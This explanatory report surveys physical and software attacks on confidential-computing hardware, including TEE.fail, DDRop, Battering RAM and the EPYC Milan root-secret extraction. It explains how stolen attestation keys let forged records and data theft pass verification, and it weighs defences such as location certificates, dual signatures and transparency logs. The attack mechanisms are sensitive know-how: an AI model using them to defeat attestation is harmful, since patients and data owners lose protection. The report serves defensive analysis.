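| Attack | Access | Equipment | What the attacker gets | Products | Vendor's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap, 2025 | Physical | Under $1,000 | Attestation keys | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Out of scope |
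| Battering RAM, 2025 | Physical | A cheap interposer | Power to read and change protected memory | Servers with DDR4 | Out of scope |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Physical | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys; secrets from AMD CVMs | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, all with DDR5 | Out of scope |
| EPYC Milan attack, May 2026 | Control of the host's software and firmware | None | The chip's root secret | First generation of AMD SEV-SNP | An old flaw, mitigated in 2021 |
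| DDRop, September 2026 | Brief physical access and control of the host's software | Under $200 | Control of TDX CVMs and forged reports; less on SEV-SNP | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Out of scope |

### TEE.fail and DDRop

*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) traces both TEE.fail and Battering RAM to the deterministic memory encryption in current server chips. The same data at the same address produce the same encrypted bytes until the key changes. Someone who watches the traffic between processor and memory can't decrypt it directly, but can recognize repeated values and gradually work out what they stand for.

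In *Poster*, a summary of their TEE.fail research, Chuang, Seto and colleagues report building an interposer from second-hand parts with tweezers and a soldering iron. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. They attacked fully updated Intel machines that had Intel's best attestation status, "UpToDate", and extracted the provisioning certification key, which vouches for a machine's attestation keys. They could then create their own attestation keys and sign quotes for software running outside any TEE. The attack takes about 15 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual.

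With the stolen key, an attacker can also defeat GPU attestation, even if the quote includes a hash of the GPU's report. Chuang and colleagues presented a report from an NVIDIA GPU in a different computer as if it came from their own, and ran AI programs with no protection while passing NVIDIA's attestation.

The result for AMD is narrower. Chuang and colleagues took a signing key from a program inside a CVM on a Zen 5 processor, but they don't report taking the key that signs AMD's attestations. The attack worked with ciphertext hiding on because that feature stops the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory but doesn't stop a device on the memory bus. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory.

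TEE.fail's interposer only reads memory traffic, and its second-hand equipment works only if the attacker slows the memory down, which somebody might notice. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a compact board that works at full speed and takes minutes to install. It silently discards selected writes, so the processor later reads old data as if they were current. The old data still decrypt correctly, and the encryption doesn't check how old they are. On TDX, the researchers used this to put a CVM into debug mode and forge attestation reports. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that they have released the design and code, and that a simple software patch isn't feasible.

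### A root secret extracted by software

The attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors needs no physical access, and it undermines the rule that a stolen key should stop working after a firmware update. AMD's chips derive their signing keys from a root secret by repeated hashing. In simplified form, the seed for firmware version v, a number from 0 to 255, is:

seed(v) = root secret, hashed 255 − v times

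The chip hashes its root secret 235 times to get the seed for firmware version 20, and 234 times for version 21. A thief who has the seed for version 20 can hash it once more to get the seed for version 19, but can't reverse a hash to get the one for version 21. The real design repeats this for the bootloader, the SEV firmware and the processor's microcode. A thief who has the root secret can compute the key for every version, including ones AMD hasn't released yet.

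Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted this secret on Milan, the first generation with SEV-SNP. The attacker must control the host's software and be able to replace the firmware stored on the motherboard, which an administrator can do remotely. A flaw in code that AMD can't change after manufacture lets the attacker run a program on the security processor. The attack also exploits a flaw in the protection of the fuses that store the secret, which AMD had protected against reading but not properly against writing.

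According to AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026), running unauthorized code this way is a "legacy attack" that AMD mitigated in 2021 and that no longer works on newer firmware. Shen and Qin also publish AMD's answer about the fuses, in which an internal expert saw no need for action because an attacker has to exploit the older flaw first.

That answer is inadequate because the operator chooses the firmware. A dishonest operator can install an old version, extract the secret, and then sign reports with the newest version number. That forged number will satisfy any minimum the hospital group sets, so its key broker should refuse Milan processors altogether.

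Researchers published two more software attacks on SEV-SNP, Mior and Skyfall, in November 2026. Both let someone who controls the hypervisor read data inside a CVM, Khandelwal reports in *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets*. Mior also requires control of the BIOS, the firmware that starts the server, and lets the attacker change the CVM's memory and fake its signed report. Skyfall collects data left behind in the processor's cache, according to *SKYFALL*, the researchers' own page.

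Flaws exploited through software are often easier to fix than those exploited through physical attacks. After researchers found that an administrator could load malicious microcode, AMD issued an update, and a CVM can confirm from its attestation report that the machine has the update. The Milan flaws are harder to fix because one is in permanent code and the other is in the circuits around the fuses.

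### What the chip makers promise

Intel and AMD both exclude physical attacks from their threat models, which define the attackers a product should withstand. Intel says its memory encryption gives limited secrecy against someone with physical access, and no protection against altered or replayed data. Because it had already said this in 2021, Intel assigned no vulnerability number to WireTap or Battering RAM. Intel keeps to this position in *TEE.fail* (2025). In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD likewise announces no plans for a fix.

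The companies sometimes protect against more than they promise to. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists updates for a flaw that AMD considers outside its threat model. AMD also added a startup check after BadRAM, an attack that made two memory addresses point to the same location. Asad and colleagues note that attestation reports now show whether the machine completed this check. Battering RAM evades the check by creating the false addresses only after startup.

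Asad and colleagues also point out that AMD trusts the company that houses the machine not to attack it physically but distrusts the company that runs the hypervisor, even though in a cloud these are usually the same company. The distinction still has some value in a cloud, because many administrators can reach the hypervisor from their desks while few people can open a server. It has much less value for encrypted weights in the clinic chain's own server room. Chuang and colleagues found the same mismatch in blockchain systems, which often use TEEs to avoid trusting the operator.

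### A cloud data center and a clinic's server room

Google's data centers have armed guards, biometric locks, constant surveillance and six layers of physical access control, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. An attacker would have to bring in equipment, fit it to a running server and get the results out, and several people would probably have to help or ignore it. A single whistleblower could cost the cloud company far more than the stolen data were worth.

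Guards offer no protection against a court or a government agency. The essay's author worries about national security letters, which the US government uses to demand records and which can forbid the recipient from telling its customer. The government issued more than 11,000 of them in 2023. The author thinks an agency could use legal pressure to make a cloud company capture data around a TEE and to make a chip maker hand over a machine's root key. The author admits that getting the key this way is speculative, since it assumes that Intel and AMD keep those keys.

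The clinic chain's server room may have only a locked door, and the chain's own staff hold the key. If the chain wants the weights, it can take the server offline for a weekend, call it maintenance and attempt a physical attack repeatedly. The developer will see at most a missed renewal message. The equipment costs under $1,000, probably less than a license for a valuable model. This is why RAND's top security levels for weights require protection against physical attacks.

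The developer could supply the server, seal the case and inspect it from time to time. A broken seal would reveal an attack, but only after the weights had been stolen. For a very valuable model, the developer would do better to put the server in a data center run by a company that both sides trust.

### What one stolen key does to the chain

Suppose an employee of the cloud operator can copy the hospital group's encrypted records. The employee buys a used Intel server, takes it home and extracts its signing key. They send the key broker a forged quote containing the agreed program's measurement, the broker's fresh random number and their own public key. The broker confirms that the signature leads back to Intel and that the measurement matches, so it releases the key to the records and logs an ordinary, successful attestation.

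The hospital group can change its encryption key after discovering the theft, but that protects only future uploads. Patients can't change their medical histories the way they can change a password, and leaked weights can't be recalled.

A developer with a stolen key could also forge records. It could train its model on data it had no right to use, then sign a fine-tuning record falsely listing the hash of the hospital group's dataset. It could invent the evaluation record too. Unless the agreed layout named the individual chips allowed to sign, all six of the clinic chain's checks would succeed, because the developer can copy every hash they require.

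The mistake then affects everyone who builds on the model. If ten companies adapt it, their own records may be accurate, but each one refers back to the forged record. A verification service that saves its results, as in Atlas, would also have to find and discard every result that relied on the forged record.

A signature made with a stolen key cannot be told apart from one made by the chip, since the thief and the chip perform the same calculation. Once the theft is known, even genuine records from that machine become doubtful. The clinic chain can stop using a model with a forged history and ask for a new one, but it cannot make exposed patient files secret again.

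### Revocation

Chip makers can revoke the certificate of a stolen key only after somebody notices the theft. TEE.fail made its theft easy to notice by running a public bot that produced fake attestations with a genuine key. Intel revoked the key's certificate in November 2025 and told verifiers to download a new revocation list. The checking tool supplied with the bot contained an older list, so it continued to accept the fakes.

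A real thief would use the key sparingly and tell nobody. *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform* (Elod), a question on Intel's forum, points out that someone could also extract a key months or years before a buyer installs a second-hand processor, and asks how to restore trust in such a machine. The thread shows no reply. One partial answer is to buy new processors and reset them before use. Intel's factory reset gives a machine a new identity, so old statements about who owns it no longer match.

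### Proving who holds the machine

A normal attestation doesn't show where a machine is. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* gives the example of Google's cloud, where a TDX quote contains no signature from Google. Anyone could run Google's published firmware on a computer at home and get a similar quote. The guards therefore protect the hospital group only if its key broker can also verify that the machine is inside the guarded building.

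Sakurai, who works at a Japanese confidential computing company, proposes a simple way to do this. Each processor has a unique identifier that appears in its attestation evidence or in the chip maker's certificate. The organization that houses the machine issues a signed certificate containing this identifier. The key broker checks the attestation as usual and confirms that the processor's identifier matches the one in the organization's certificate.

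A key stolen from a used server doesn't help an attacker here, because the chip maker's certificate ties the key to that server's identifier, which the cloud operator never signed. In tests, the extra check added about 5 milliseconds. The operator can also withdraw its certificate without waiting for the chip maker, for example when it sells a machine.

Other proposals differ mainly in who makes the statement about the machine:

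| System | Who vouches for the machine | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | A registered cloud company, through a key that AMD certifies | Only for AMD chips and, in practice, cloud companies |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The owner or another party that signs for it | Only for Intel chips |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The data center's operator, through a separate security chip or a virtual one | Slower, and the security chip may have flaws of its own |
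| Proof of Cloud | A group of organizations whose members inspect machines | Inspecting every machine takes a lot of work |
| TEE Anchor | Any organization that houses machines | Everyone must trust that organization's physical security |

VLEK offers little extra safety on Milan. Shen and Qin explain that the chip receives this key over a channel protected by its ordinary signing key, so a thief with the root secret could probably obtain both keys.

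Intel is still developing its version. *Platform Ownership Endorsements* (Benny_Intel) announced a first tool that only extracted the machines' identifiers. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) then set out a draft format for the signed statements. Intel's software makes them valid for five years by default, and the format has no built-in way to revoke them. If a cloud company sold a server after two years, the statement could remain valid for three more, so the draft recommends shorter periods.

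Evidence about a machine's owner may also help against diversion attacks, which redirect a connection from the intended TEE to another running the same software. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers tested seven ways of tying an attestation to an encrypted connection, and none prevented a related attack that relays attestation evidence. Sakurai argues that both attacks are harmless if every accepted machine is physically safe, but this assumes the software inside never leaks its keys.

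None of these systems solves the developer's problem with the clinic chain. A certificate could prove that the server is in the chain's building, but that is where the developer fears an attack. The certificates work best when a third party, such as a large cloud company, holds the machine and has little interest in its contents.

### Second signatures, dates and repeated work

Requiring evidence from two chip makers makes a record harder to forge. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of breaking Intel's evidence and, independently, a 5% chance of breaking AMD's. If the clinic chain accepts only results that both machines have signed, the chance of a successful forgery falls to 0.25%. But both machines need the patient records, so the chance that at least one leaks them rises to 9.75%. The essay likewise argues that adding operators strengthens integrity and weakens secrecy.

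The benefit is smaller than calculated here because the risks aren't independent. DDRop affects both makers' processors, and an attacker with an Intel interposer could buy a used Milan processor. The two machines' outputs must also match, so this approach works better for reproducible builds, data preparation and simple tests than for training, where small numerical differences are normal.

Data Center Execution Assurance combines different sources of trust without running the work twice. *Mind the Gap*, a post by its designers, describes one root of trust from the chip maker and another from the data center's operator. Sakurai notes that reading the separate security chip takes about 550 milliseconds, or 300 milliseconds for a virtual one. That delay would be a nuisance if it were added to every question a clinic asks, but it hardly matters for a training run that lasts hours.

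Timestamps in a transparency log can keep some records trustworthy after a key is stolen. If the developer registered its fine-tuning record on March 3 and a thief took the machine's key in June, the thief can't have forged that record or backdated another one to March 3. But the clinic chain can rely on the date only if it knows the key was stolen later, and it can't know that if a previous owner of the machine might have extracted the key.

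The log can also help expose a theft. The hospital group could search it for training entries that contain its dataset's hash and come from chips it never approved. A thief who used the key only to decrypt the dataset would leave no such entry.

Repeating a sample of the training steps provides evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's hardware key. The clinic chain can't repeat steps that used private records, but the hospital group already has those records. If the developer lets it use the training code and a few checkpoints, perhaps inside a TEE from another maker, the group can repeat several segments itself. This check would immediately expose a completely invented run, but it might miss changes to only a few segments. A matching result also wouldn't show whether the records had leaked.

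For a model that affects patients, the most useful combination is probably a short list of approved chips in a guarded data center, log entries from the day of the run, and a repeat of a few segments of the run. Together, these make forgery considerably harder, but only the list of chips also helps keep the records secret.

### Memory encryption that resists these attacks

Better memory encryption would address the cause. Intel's older SGX, on consumer chips, changed the encryption with every write, so repeated data looked different each time. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel gave this up on servers to raise protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB.

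Detecting old data is difficult because the processor has to keep track of what is current. It could store a counter for each block of memory and increase it at every write, but one terabyte contains about 17 billion 64-byte blocks. At 8 bytes each, the counters would take up around 137 GB, far more than fits on the chip. The processor would have to keep them in ordinary memory and protect them with something like a Merkle tree, which would add reads and writes to many memory operations.

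Intel's newer server chips offer an integrity mode that attaches a check value to data in memory, which Intel recommends for defending against attacks like Battering RAM. It would probably not stop DDRop, because old data would still have the check value that was correct when the processor wrote it. The mode also doesn't make the encryption vary from one write to the next.

Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, no microcode update can change the memory encryption on existing processors. Programs could disguise their data before writing them to memory, but The Hacker News reports that such countermeasures are likely to be expensive. As of 2026, Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix. Even if a new processor solved the problem, verifiers would have to stop accepting evidence from the millions of older ones.

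### Dependence on a few chip makers

Confidential computing replaces trust in the cloud company's administrators with trust in the processor's maker. Asad and colleagues call this "concentrated trust in one" company. Most large AI jobs also need NVIDIA's GPUs, so the hospital group usually depends on two makers, and a failure at either can expose its records. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American, which matters to a foreign hospital that worries about US legal orders.

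These companies also decide which attacks count as flaws, which keys to revoke and how long to support a product. In October 2026, Intel announced that its Diamond Rapids server processors would be the last to include SGX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. Intel will support existing SGX machines into the early 2030s and concentrate on TDX. Imamura's secret audits and Laminator both run in SGX, so anyone using them on later processors will have to adapt them. TDX currently relies on SGX programs to sign its quotes, so Intel will need another way to sign them.

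Provenance records may need to last longer than the products that signed them. If the clinic chain still uses its model in ten years, it will need the chip maker's old certificates and revocation lists to check the training record. It should save copies now, with a log receipt showing that the signature was valid at the time. The copies won't include warnings about thefts discovered later, so somebody will have to keep collecting those.

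Researchers are also working on chips that require users to place less trust in the manufacturer. The Trustless TEE Initiative plans open designs that outsiders can inspect, and signing keys that the chip recreates from tiny physical irregularities instead of storing them. Probing the chip would tend to destroy those irregularities. The signing component alone is a four-year program, and the complete TEE still needs a feasibility study.
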